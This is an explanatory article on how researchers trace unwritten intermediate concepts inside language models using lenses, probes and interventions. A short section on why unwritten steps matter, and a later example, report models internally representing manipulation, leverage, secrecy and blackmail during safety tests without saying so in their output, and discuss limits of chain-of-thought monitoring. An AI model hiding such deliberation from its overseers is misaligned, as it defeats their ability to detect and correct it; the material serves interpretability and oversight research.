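# Tracing and scoring chains of intermediate concepts inside language models

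## What a reasoning path inside a language model is

A reasoning path inside a language model is the series of concepts that the model works out between reading a prompt and producing an answer, without writing them down. A standard example, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would first work out that the state is Texas, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If the model also takes this step, it does so in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. To trace a reasoning path, researchers look for concepts such as Texas in the activations, arrange them into a chain, and assess how well the chain describes what the model computed.

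*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, calls this implicit reasoning. In explicit reasoning, the model writes out its steps as text, called a chain of thought, before answering.

### The grid of layers and positions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token's place in the sequence is its position. If every word and punctuation mark of the Dallas prompt counts as one token, the prompt has ten positions, with "Dallas" at the ninth and "is" at the tenth. The sequence then passes through a stack of processing stages called layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, has 96 of them. We can picture this as a grid, with positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Each cell is one layer at one position.

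At each position the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, which every layer reads from and adds to. This is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers communicate only through it. The vector may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, give the update that each layer makes. Leaving out some rescaling, it is

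h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + Attention(ℓ, t) + MLP(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t, and the two added terms are the outputs of the layer's two parts. Since layers only ever add, the vector at any height is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that the layers below have written at that position. What one layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. This is why it makes sense to look for "Texas" halfway up the model at all.

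The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately, transforming the information already there and often adding stored facts. Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. At each position, a head gives a weight to every position it can read from, mixes information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the mixture to the residual stream at the current position. Without attention, a model would have to continue the Dallas prompt from the word "is" alone. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, which can learn only which tokens tend to follow a given token.

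At the top of the grid, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the last vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the final position, so anything it has computed about Dallas must reach the column above "is" to affect the answer.

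### Hops, bridge entities and intermediate concepts

Much of the vocabulary for such questions comes from *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024). The paper treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and the relation as a function that takes the subject to the object. The Dallas prompt combines two facts. The relation "state containing" takes Dallas to Texas, and "capital of" takes Texas to Austin. If we call these relations r₁ and r₂, the answer to the prompt is r₂(r₁(Dallas)). Each step from one concept to the next is a hop. Texas is the bridge entity, because it is the object of the first fact and the subject of the second. The prompt refers to it only by a description, "the state containing Dallas".

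Longer questions follow the same pattern. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a k-hop question by the rule eᵢ₊₁ = rᵢ(eᵢ), for i from 0 to k−1. Here e₀ is the subject that the question names, eₖ is the answer, and the k−1 entities between them are the bridge entities.

An intermediate concept is anything the model must work out to reach an answer that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Bridge entities are intermediate concepts in factual questions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, includes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", where the intermediate concept is "spider", and the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, where the intermediate concepts are 21 and 42.

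A model need not answer a question in the way its wording suggests. As Liu and colleagues point out, it might take the hops one at a time, or it might encode the combined relation and go straight from Dallas to Austin. A route that reaches the right answer without passing through the intermediate concept is a shortcut. A model can also use both routes at once. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that this happens for the Dallas prompt, based on an attribution graph, which maps which internal features contribute to which others. The route matters when correcting a model's knowledge. Yang and colleagues note that if a model recalls complex facts whole, editing the underlying simple facts will never be enough, because the change cannot propagate to the complex ones.

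### Which cells can influence which

Information at layer ℓ and position t can affect only later layers, at the same position or later ones, so a change at cell (ℓ, t) can reach cell (ℓ′, t′) only if ℓ′ > ℓ and t′ ≥ t. The layers run in order, and a causal mask lets the token at position i attend only to positions j ≤ i (*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, 2025). Developers impose the mask so that a model in training to predict the next token cannot use that token to make its prediction. The attention heads of layer ℓ read the states that layer ℓ−1 left at the current and all preceding positions, while the MLP handles each position on its own (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026).

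In the Dallas prompt, the words "capital", "state" and "containing" all come before "Dallas", so no layer at those positions can hold Texas as the result of the first hop from Dallas. A method that reads "Texas" at the word "state" has picked up either noise or a guess from the earlier words. The result of the first hop can appear only in the layers at "Dallas" and "is". *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) uses the same argument for questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of" a named person, where the tokens before the name cannot contain information about the bridge entities.

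Whether one concept can contribute to another depends on their layers as much as on their token positions. If "Texas" first forms over "Dallas" in the last layer, no later attention layer can carry it to "is", so it cannot contribute to the prediction of "Austin" there. Similarly, if "Austin" forms over "is" at layer 20 and "Texas" forms over "Dallas" only at layer 25, the "Austin" at layer 20 cannot have come from that "Texas".

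A model with 30 layers reading ten tokens has 300 cells, which make 89,700 ordered pairs of different cells. Under the rule, the first cell can influence the second in only 23,925 of those pairs, about 27%. Finding out whether information actually passed between the two cells in any of these pairs requires an experiment.

The reachability rule covers a single pass through the layers. Once the model has written a token, that token enters at the bottom of a new column, where the layers can process it from the start. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, observe that in standard transformers this is the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones. Some newer models use a continuous chain of thought, in which the final hidden state is fed back in as the next input in place of a written token.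 Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, discuss one such method, COCONUT, along with full-bandwidth transformers, which can also carry hidden states forward from token to token. In models like these, a concept at the top of one column can affect the bottom of the next, so the rule as given here would wrongly exclude some chains.

### Candidate chains

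A candidate chain is a proposed route to an answer, given as an ordered list of concepts, each tied to a cell of the grid. For the Dallas prompt, the chain might be Texas at layer 15 over "Dallas", then Austin at layer 24 over "is" (the layer numbers are invented). Each cell must be able to reach the next one under the reachability rule.

Chains can have different shapes. In the two-hop questions of *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the bridge entity had a high probability at the first relation word by layer 5. Above that layer, the probability of the answer began to rise at the second relation word, so a chain built from these observations moves up and to the right. In the four-hop questions of *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, only the last token before the answer consistently encoded all the bridge entities, so a chain can run straight up that token's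 column.

To find concepts in cells, researchers use a lens, which turns a residual-stream vector into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens, or a probe, which is a small classifier that they train to detect one property in the activations. The score or rank that such a tool gives a concept in one cell is a reading. A concept may give a high reading in many cells at once, so the same prompt usually allows several candidate chains, and researchers need some way to choose between them. They can score a chain on four things:

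- Order: whether the concepts become readable in the sequence that the question requires, with Texas before Austin.
- Strength: how high each concept's reading is in its cell.
- Causal links: how much a change to one concept alters the next concept and the answer.
- Final confidence: the probability that the model gives its answer at the output.

### Decodable, used, and used as a step

A concept is decodable if a lens or probe can recover it from the activations. Barez and colleagues list several ways a probe can succeed on a concept that plays no part in the answer. The probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the concept, or the concept may be left over from earlier processing and no later layer uses it. They think probes are best treated as a source of hypotheses that other methods have to test.

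Testing whether the model uses a concept requires an intervention, in which a researcher changes activations during a run to see what depends on them. A common form is activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows that a concept can be readable inside a model that barely uses it for the task at hand. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did four kinds of task with short passages whose language was evident but never named. When the passage was in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all four. The researchers then swapped the internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model now answered "French" when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still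 continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. The same pattern held across eight passages.

The model must have had some information about the passage's language to continue it, so the negative result applies only to the direction the researchers changed. Barez and colleagues make the general point that if an experiment removes information and performance does not change, the model may still hold the same information in another form or reach the answer by another path.

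Each concept in a reasoning path has to be a step towards the next, not just something the model uses. If disturbing "21" inside a model spoils its answer to (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the model uses 21 for something, but it might not compute 42 from it. If 21 is a step towards 42, replacing it with 31 should change the 42 to 62 and the answer from 49 to 69. The corresponding test for the Dallas prompt is to replace Texas with California and see whether the answer becomes Sacramento. An answer that only got worse would be much weaker evidence, because a crude enough disturbance can spoil almost any computation.

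### Why unwritten steps matter

Developers can oversee an AI system by reading its chain of thought, which Sheffield and colleagues regard as a valuable tool at present. This works only for steps that the model writes down. A model can complete a short piece of reasoning within one pass through its layers, and developers can then check it only by examining the activations. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in lens readings of the model's activations during safety tests, even when its output did not make such deliberation explicit. In a model that researchers had trained to have a tendency to write malicious code, the readings included "secretly" and "trick".

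The number of layers limits how much a standard transformer can work out in this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate the limit for Google's Gemma 3 models by counting the longest possible sequence of elementary operations between one token and the next. Their upper bounds range from 4,490 operations for the smallest model they analysed to 11,662 for the largest. An elementary operation is something like a single addition or multiplication, so one hop of reasoning may take a great many of them. Sheffield and colleagues, who measure depth in a similar way, find that it has grown only slowly across recent open-weight models. They also cite OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the computation graphs of the company's frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. Designs that feed hidden states back into the model could greatly increase the depth, which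 would allow longer chains that never appear in text.

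## Reading concepts from each layer and position

To build a candidate chain, researchers first need to know which concepts each cell of the grid contains. The model turns a residual-stream vector into words only after the final layer, where it normalises the vector (rescales it to a standard size) and applies the unembedding matrix. A lens applies the same two operations to vectors from lower layers. Lenses differ mainly in what they do to the vector beforehand.

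### The logit lens

The logit lens does nothing to the vector beforehand. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, give the formula as

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

where h is the vector from the cell, norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The output is a probability for every token. We can think of it as what the model would predict if all the layers above the cell added nothing.

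*J-Space* (2026), an article published on the AI platform Hugging Face, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the lens first gave ordinary continuations such as "been" and "not", starting at layer 15. The intermediate concept, "spider", became readable after layer 26, along with "legs", before the answer, "eight", appeared at layer 29.

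The logit lens assumes that a concept lies along the same direction in the middle layers of a model as in the last layers. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that a model doesn't have to work this way. Only the last layers have to align with the unembedding, and an earlier layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation.

A toy example shows how the logit lens can mislead. Suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates, and the unembedding scores "Austin" by the first and "Texas" by the second. Layer 15 stores Texas in the first coordinate, and later layers move it to the second. The vector (3, 0) at layer 15 then stands for Texas, but the logit lens gives Austin a score of 3 and Texas a score of 0. A researcher would wrongly conclude that layer 15 already represents the answer, when it represents only the intermediate concept.

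### The tuned lens

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, dealt with this problem by training a translation for each layer. The tuned lens multiplies the vector by a matrix A and adds a constant vector b, called the bias, before the usual last step:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A(ℓ)h + b(ℓ)))

Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts only A and b to bring the lens output at layer ℓ as close as possible to the model's final prediction on ordinary text. In tests on models with up to 20 billion parameters, Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens was more reliable than the logit lens and predicted the final output better. They also found that the logit lens failed altogether on two families of open models, BLOOM and OPT.

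This training goal works well for studying how early a model's prediction takes shape, but less well for tracing its reasoning path. On the Dallas prompt, the training rewards a lens for outputting "Austin" as early as it can, so a lens that output "Texas" at layer 15 would score worse.

### Patchscopes and linear probes

Patchscopes, a method from 2024, uses a language model to decode the vector. Researchers run the original prompt and copy the vector from one cell. They run a second prompt, replace the vector at one of its tokens with the copy, and let the model continue. The second prompt could be "cat → cat; hello → hello; x →", with the copied vector at the "x". If the vector encodes the concept Texas, the model should continue the pattern with "Texas".

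Since the output is ordinary text, Patchscopes can express ideas that take several words. But the result depends on the wording of the second prompt, which model runs it and where the researchers insert the vector. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* warns that methods of this kind require more computation than a lens and can produce descriptions with no basis in the original activations.

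To train a linear probe, the researcher picks a concept and collects vectors from prompts where it is present and from prompts where it is absent. Training then finds a direction w and a constant c such that a single score, w·h + c, is high for vectors h from the first group and low for those from the second. A probe can detect a concept that has no single-token name, but only if the researcher thought to look for it.

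If every training prompt about China also asked for its capital, a probe for China might learn to detect Beijing instead. The Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* guards against this in its probes for unspoken intermediate concepts. For each concept, it averages vectors over prompts that hint at the concept in different ways and ask different questions about it, then subtracts the average over all the concepts.

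### The Jacobian lens

Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in the same paper in July 2026. Like the tuned lens, it has one matrix per layer. Each matrix is calculated by measuring how changes at its layer affect the model's final layer, not by training it to match the model's output.

Suppose we add a small nudge δ to the vector at layer ℓ and position t. The nudge passes up through the remaining layers and can change the final-layer vectors at position t and at later positions. For a small enough nudge, the change at position t′ is approximately Kδ, where K is the matrix of derivatives

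K = ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

and L is the final layer. This matrix is called the Jacobian. The number in its row i and column j is the amount by which coordinate i at the top changes for each unit of change in coordinate j at layer ℓ.

The J-lens matrix is the average of these Jacobians:

J(ℓ) = E[∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)]

The average E runs over source positions t, over the same and later positions t′ ≥ t, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text that resembles pretraining data. The reading is then

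J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ)h))

In the toy example, the later layers move the value in the first coordinate to the second. If J(15) swaps the two coordinates, it turns (3, 0) into (0, 3), and the lens gives Texas 3 and Austin 0.

If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. The blog post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports using this case to check the code, and the output matched the logit lens exactly.

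Computing the matrix takes one forward pass of the model per prompt, then one backward pass for each coordinate of the final vector. *Anthropic's J-lens a research engineer's analysis* explains that each backward pass yields one row of the matrix. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, Anthropic's published code sums the effects over later positions, although the formula averages them, and skips the first 16 positions of each prompt because their activations are atypical. Once the matrix is computed, each reading takes a single matrix multiplication.

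A derivative describes the effect of small changes, but the lens multiplies J by the whole vector and uses the same J for every prompt. A J-lens reading therefore gives the words that a vector tends to make the model output, now or later, across many contexts, but does not predict what the remaining layers will do with the vector in a particular prompt.

### Averaging over contexts

A Jacobian from a single prompt doesn't separate the concept that a vector carries from how the model uses that concept in that prompt. On the Dallas prompt, a nudge towards Texas raises the score of "Austin" because the prompt asks for a capital. A lens that used only this Jacobian would read the Texas direction as "Austin".

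An example with invented numbers shows the reason for averaging over prompts. Suppose ten prompts each use Texas differently, such as to name its capital, its largest city or its governor, and in each one a nudge towards Texas raises the score of "Texas" by 1 and the score of that prompt's answer by 3. The answer gains more in any single prompt, but averaged over all ten, "Texas" still gains 1 while each answer gains only 0.3. Including later positions also helps, because a model may output a word long after computing it.

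An average of many matrices need not resemble any of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, demonstrate this for four open models and then work out which directions survive. For a direction v of length 1, the length of Jv is the product of three quantities:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the effect that a nudge along v has at the top. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1: ρ_τ measures how far the effects at different later positions point the same way, and ρ_c measures the same thing across contexts. A direction with an average effect of 10 keeps a length of 8.1 if both factors are 0.9, but only 0.9 if ρ_c falls to 0.1 and ρ_τ stays at 0.9.

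The J-lens is therefore better at detecting information with a steady effect. Ostrow and colleagues give a document's topic as an example, in contrast to word type, which changes from one token to the next. The J-lens suits bridge entities fairly well, because "Texas" means much the same thing in most texts. But if the model uses a concept in an unusual way in one prompt, averaging may remove that concept's direction, so a missing J-lens reading is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

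*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) offers another justification, arguing that the averaged Jacobian approximates the best possible linear readout. Ostrow and colleagues object that the argument relies on activations following a normal distribution. Real activations have heavy tails, with a few values far larger than the rest. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* does include terms for deviations from a normal distribution, so the dispute is over how accurate the approximation is in real models.

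### J-lens vectors and the J-space

The matrix W_U J(ℓ) has one row per token. Each row is a J-lens vector, the direction at layer ℓ that stands for that token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes a token's score as the inner product of the cell's vector with the token's direction, after folding in the fixed weights of the final normalisation. The rest of the normalisation divides every score by the same positive number, so the ranking doesn't change.

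Researchers can use these vectors to rank the whole vocabulary or to look up the score for a single word, such as "Texas". They can also approximate the cell's vector as a sum of a few J-lens vectors with positive weights. This gives a less repetitive list than a plain ranking, which may have "spider", "spiders" and other closely related words at the top.

The J-space is the set of all vectors that such a sum can produce exactly, usually with at most 25 J-lens vectors. Without a limit, J-lens vectors could add up to any vector, because a vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has coordinates.

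Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance, so the J-lens cannot list most of what a model represents. Ostrow and colleagues proved that a direction that ranks high in the J-lens matrix can explain almost none of the variance or nearly all of it. We therefore cannot judge how much a concept matters to the answer from its share of variance alone.

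### How the lenses compare on intermediate concepts

On the spider prompt in Gemma 3 4B, the J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24. At layer 25 it switched to body parts such as "legs" and "claws". The logit lens did not show "spider" until after layer 26.

Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one prompt, the model had to give the colour of Mars without being told the planet's name. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% of the model's depth it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% depth onwards. "Mars" appeared lower in some tuned-lens lists, but a chain made from the top-ranked tokens would have omitted it and suggested that the model went straight to the answer.

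They then tested the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. They counted a concept as recovered at k if it was among the lens's top k tokens in at least one layer, at one chosen position. They plotted the share of concepts recovered against the logarithm of k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1.

The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-hop questions and for passages that hint at an unnamed idea, and larger for arithmetic, rhyme planning, misspelled words and prompts in other languages. The tuned lens came last, and recovered almost nothing on the rhymes and the hinting passages. In those two sets, the next token at the reading position was only a line break or a full stop, so a lens that predicts the next token was unlikely to recover the concept.

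Results from small models are mixed. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online guide, repeated the comparison on an open model with 0.8 billion parameters. On two-hop questions, the J-lens scored 0.530 and the logit lens scored 0.262. But in *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, which used a model from 2019, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens on one measure in all 11 layers.

The test used by Gurnee and colleagues credits a lens for finding a concept at any layer and does not penalize it for listing irrelevant words elsewhere. Someone tracing an unfamiliar prompt does not know the right concept beforehand and has to pick it out from everything else on the lists, so the test probably makes the task look easier than it is.

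Gurnee and colleagues also removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the activations. On two-hop questions, removing the J-lens direction changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. This result is better evidence that the J-lens finds directions the model uses, because it does not depend on whether a reader finds the list of words sensible.

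When the task was to predict the model's next token, the order reversed. The tuned lens was the most accurate at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. The best lens depends on whether we want to predict the model's next token or identify the intermediate concepts it is computing.

The lenses also agree with each other to different degrees at different depths:

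| Depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | J-lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Mostly noise | Mostly noise | A guess that hardly depends on the vector |
| About 38–58% | Intermediate concepts begin to appear | Mostly noise | The expected output |
| About 62–92% | Intermediate concepts | Intermediate concepts begin to appear | The expected output |
| Last few layers | The next token | The next token | The next token |

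The tuned lens's advantage in the first third of the layers came almost entirely from its bias, the constant it adds to every vector. When the researchers removed the bias, the tuned lens's readings nearly matched those of the logit lens. So at these depths the tuned lens was hardly using the activation and was giving tokens that are likely in general.

### Noise in the early layers

Barez and colleagues put the J-lens's most informative range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38–92% of the model's depth. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell why readings from earlier layers were so noisy. Those layers might not yet contain concepts that the model could put into words, or they might contain them in a form that the J-lens cannot read because the layers are far from the final one.

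*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* provides evidence that the lens is at least part of the problem. The suspected cause is that errors build up as the derivatives pass backwards through many layers. The R-lens leaves the J-lens formula and the model's own computation unchanged but simplifies the backward pass, for instance by treating the scaling factor in each normalisation as a constant.

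On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens gave "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, while the J-lens did not give it until layer 14. At the word "Verona" in another prompt, the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. The R-lens's improvement over the J-lens grew with model size, and the smallest models showed none.

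"Japan" at layer 2 could be just an association with sushi that the model never uses. To test this, the researchers removed the R-lens directions for the intermediate concepts from the activations while the models answered 30 two-hop questions. Even when they did so only in the first half of the layers, accuracy fell more than it did when they removed J-lens or logit-lens directions, in all but two of the smaller models. The early directions therefore generally seem to matter to the answer.

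They also trained linear probes to distinguish ten concepts of the same kind, such as ten athletes, and noted the earliest layer at which a probe was almost always right. The R-lens usually detected the concept closer to that layer than the J-lens did. The layer at which a concept first appears therefore depends on both the lens and the model. In a chain whose layer numbers come from the J-lens, a concept may be placed a dozen layers too late.

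### Choices made in fitting the lens

The J-lens formula measures effects on the final layer, but this may not be the best default. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues used the second-to-last layer instead. They found that including the final layer sometimes made the readings noisier, and suggested that this layer mostly adjusts the next-token prediction and carries less meaning. Using the second-to-last layer slightly improved the recovery of intermediate concepts.

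They also tried holding the attention weights fixed, so that a nudge could change what a head copied but not which positions it attended to. This sometimes increased the effect of removing a concept's direction. Overall, the results were similar across the versions they tested.

The matrix also depends on the choice of text, though the amount needed seems small. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens did better than both other lenses with as few as ten prompts, and adding more helped only modestly. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) fitted a lens of this type to Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, and found that the pattern of relationships between token directions in different layers was nearly the same with 100 prompts as with 1,000. Gurnee and colleagues also tried restricting the kind of text and leaving out certain positions, but saw no meaningful improvement. These tests measure average performance,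 so they could miss a concept that behaves differently in specialised text.

The J++-lens, by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey, averages the Jacobians differently. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and averages the Jacobians within each cluster. It then combines the eight matrices, using weights fitted to help the lens recover known intermediate concepts. One fitting task is to give the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood, for which the lens should show "heart".

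This makes the J++-lens depend on labelled tasks. The fitting uses questions the model answers correctly and assumes the model worked out the intermediate concept each time. If the model sometimes took a shortcut, the lens might learn to show a step the model skipped, which would be a serious fault in a tool for tracing reasoning.

### Concepts of several tokens

A lens can show a concept directly only if the vocabulary has a single token for it. In one test by Gurnee and colleagues, a model was considering blackmail, and the J-lens showed "black" and "ext". In another, the intermediate concept was photosynthesis, and the best reading was "phot". This is a serious limitation for factual questions, because many bridge entities are people, whose names often take several tokens.

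The researchers built a "template lens" with a vocabulary of about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that led up to the word and stopped just before it. The researchers averaged the model's vectors at the ends of these passages, then adjusted the average to emphasize what distinguished that word from the others.

On 126 questions whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long, the J-lens did well on single tokens and much worse on longer concepts, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skipped to the answer too early, and a few irrelevant words kept appearing near the top of its lists. The template lens seems better suited to checking whether a long name is present than to establishing which concept came first.

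The oracle lens, a version that needs more compute, uses two additional trained models to describe a vector in short phrases. On the blackmail test it produced "personal leverage over him". Phrases like this can express how concepts relate, which a list of tokens cannot. If a list contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", the researcher supplies the idea that the spider has eight legs.

### The Geometric Lens and the problem of ground truth

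When two lenses disagree about a cell, it is hard to tell which one is right. The Geometric Lens is a proposed method that defines a vector's meaning by the structure of the model itself. Its developers argue that existing lenses all define that meaning by something outside the model, such as a collection of texts or a second prompt.

The developers' argument begins with networks that use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. Such a network divides the space of possible vectors into a huge number of regions, and within each region its output is a linear function of its input. If a model reads one token and predicts one token, the regions can be made small enough that every vector in a region leads to the same prediction. The developers claim that this predicted token is the true meaning of any vector in the region.

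With longer prompts, attention can bring in information from other positions and move a vector into a region with a different label. To read a vector, the Geometric Lens therefore removes what attention in the layers above would bring in from other positions, but keeps what the position passes to itself. It then runs the vector through the remaining layers and takes the model's resulting prediction as the reading.

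In tests on the model Phi-2 with the prompt "The capital of France is", the Geometric Lens ranked "Paris" without a leading space first at around layers 20–25, before the grammatically correct version with a space replaced it. The logit lens and Patchscopes showed no such peak for the version without a space. Another prompt described a fictional world in which Marseille and Lyon had swapped names, then asked for the city of the Louvre. The model answered "Lyon", but the Geometric Lens ranked "Paris" first at a middle layer. The developers caution that these patterns do not appear for every model or prompt.

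The theory omits normalisation and the information about token order that real models use. Many current models also use smooth activation functions such as GELU or SiLU, which do not produce exactly linear regions. The Geometric Lens could also miss the role of an intermediate concept, because it follows a vector only at its own position. For example, the Texas vector over "Dallas" may matter mainly because attention later carries it to "is". The J-lens includes effects on later positions, so it is better suited to tracing intermediate concepts in this respect.

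The developers acknowledge that checking any lens against ground truth is circular, because it requires already knowing the true meaning. They say one would need at least two independent ways of finding that meaning, to see whether the results agree. Their examples cannot show that a lens finds the true meaning, since a reading of "Paris" is convincing mainly because we know where the Louvre is. Researchers can still trace a reasoning path without resolving this problem, because they can test a reading from any lens with an intervention.

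## Building candidate chains from the readings

A lens turns each cell of the grid into a ranked list of words. To build a candidate chain from these lists, we have to decide which words to follow, which cell to assign each word to, and which cells to join.

### The procedure

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the concepts to look for.
2. Record the rank or probability that the lens gives each concept in every cell.
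3. Keep the cells where the reading passes a threshold, such as a rank in the top 10.
4. Reduce each concept to one cell, either the first to pass the threshold or the one with the strongest reading, called the peak.
5. Link two concepts if the first one's cell can influence the second one's under the reachability rule.

Here are some invented ranks for the Dallas prompt:

| Layer | "Texas" over "Dallas" | "Texas" over "is" | "Austin" over "is" |
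|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,400 | 9,000 | 15,000 |
| 14 | 8 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 18 | 1 | 12 | 90 |
| 22 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 26 | 40 | 30 | 1 |

With a top-10 threshold, Texas passes in four cells and Austin in two. The reachability rule allows six of the eight links between them, because the two Texas cells at layer 22 cannot influence Austin at the same layer. If we use each concept's first cell, the chain is Texas at layer 14 over "Dallas", then Austin at layer 22 over "is". If we use peaks, the layers are 18 and 26. With a top-3 threshold, we would miss the possibility that the model used Texas over "is", where Texas's best rank is 4.

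First cells are sensitive to noise because one accidental match in a low layer can misplace a concept. Liu and colleagues had this problem when they used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which each entity in a question became decodable. In low layers, Patchscopes sometimes produces more or less random text, which may happen to name the right country or city. As a check, they discarded the 90% of outputs least similar to the question. For four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, this raised the average first layer for the answer, read over the subject, from 4.6 to 10.3. The average for the first bridge entity rose only from 5.6 to 5.9, so the answer now appeared after the bridge entity at that token instead of before it. At the last token of the question, both averages moved by less than two layers.

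Peaks can show the order of concepts that become readable at about the same depth. On the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in Claude Opus 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that 21, 42 and 49 all began to climb the J-lens rankings after about the first third of the model, so a loose threshold would put their first cells close together. But 21 reached first place about 8% of the model's depth before 42, and 49 reached it only in the final layers. A peak can also come after the step it is supposed to mark, as it would if attention copied Texas from "Dallas" to "is" at layer 15 and Texas peaked at layer 18.

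We also have to choose which positions to read. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) studied five models that handle both text and images, using questions that described an object without naming it. At the last word of the description, the logit lens, tuned lens and J-lens put the object in their top ten for at most four questions per model. A lens that shows the hidden state as a picture recovered the object at the same position in at least two thirds of the questions. In two of the models, the best position was a formatting token after the question, such as the one that opens the model's answer. A grid that covers only the words of the question could therefore miss the concept.

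### Expected concepts and open searches

The simplest way to choose concepts is to work out the expected steps in advance and look only for those. The alternative is to search everything the lens shows for possible chains.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tried both on arithmetic word problems. They used small models trained with COCONUT and a similar method, CODI. Before answering, these models feed their hidden states back in as "latent tokens". Dilgren and Wiegreffe read the final layer at each latent token with the logit lens, so their chains run across token positions rather than up through the layers.

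When the solution was known, the search ran backwards. It started from the answer, looked for the numbers needed to compute it among the top ten tokens at earlier positions, and repeated this for each step. One problem asked how long someone spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The model's readings gave 30, then 40, then 70, as expected. Across four models, the search found a complete known solution for 65–93% of correctly answered problems when it could also use numbers from the question. Without those numbers, the figure for three of the models fell to 8–17%, because these models mostly encoded results rather than the numbers used to compute them.

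A search for expected steps can miss a valid chain that uses different ones. In one problem, the known solution added 36 and 40 to get 76, then added 46 to get 122. The model's readings contained 36, 46 and 122 but not 76, which suggests that the model added all three numbers at once.

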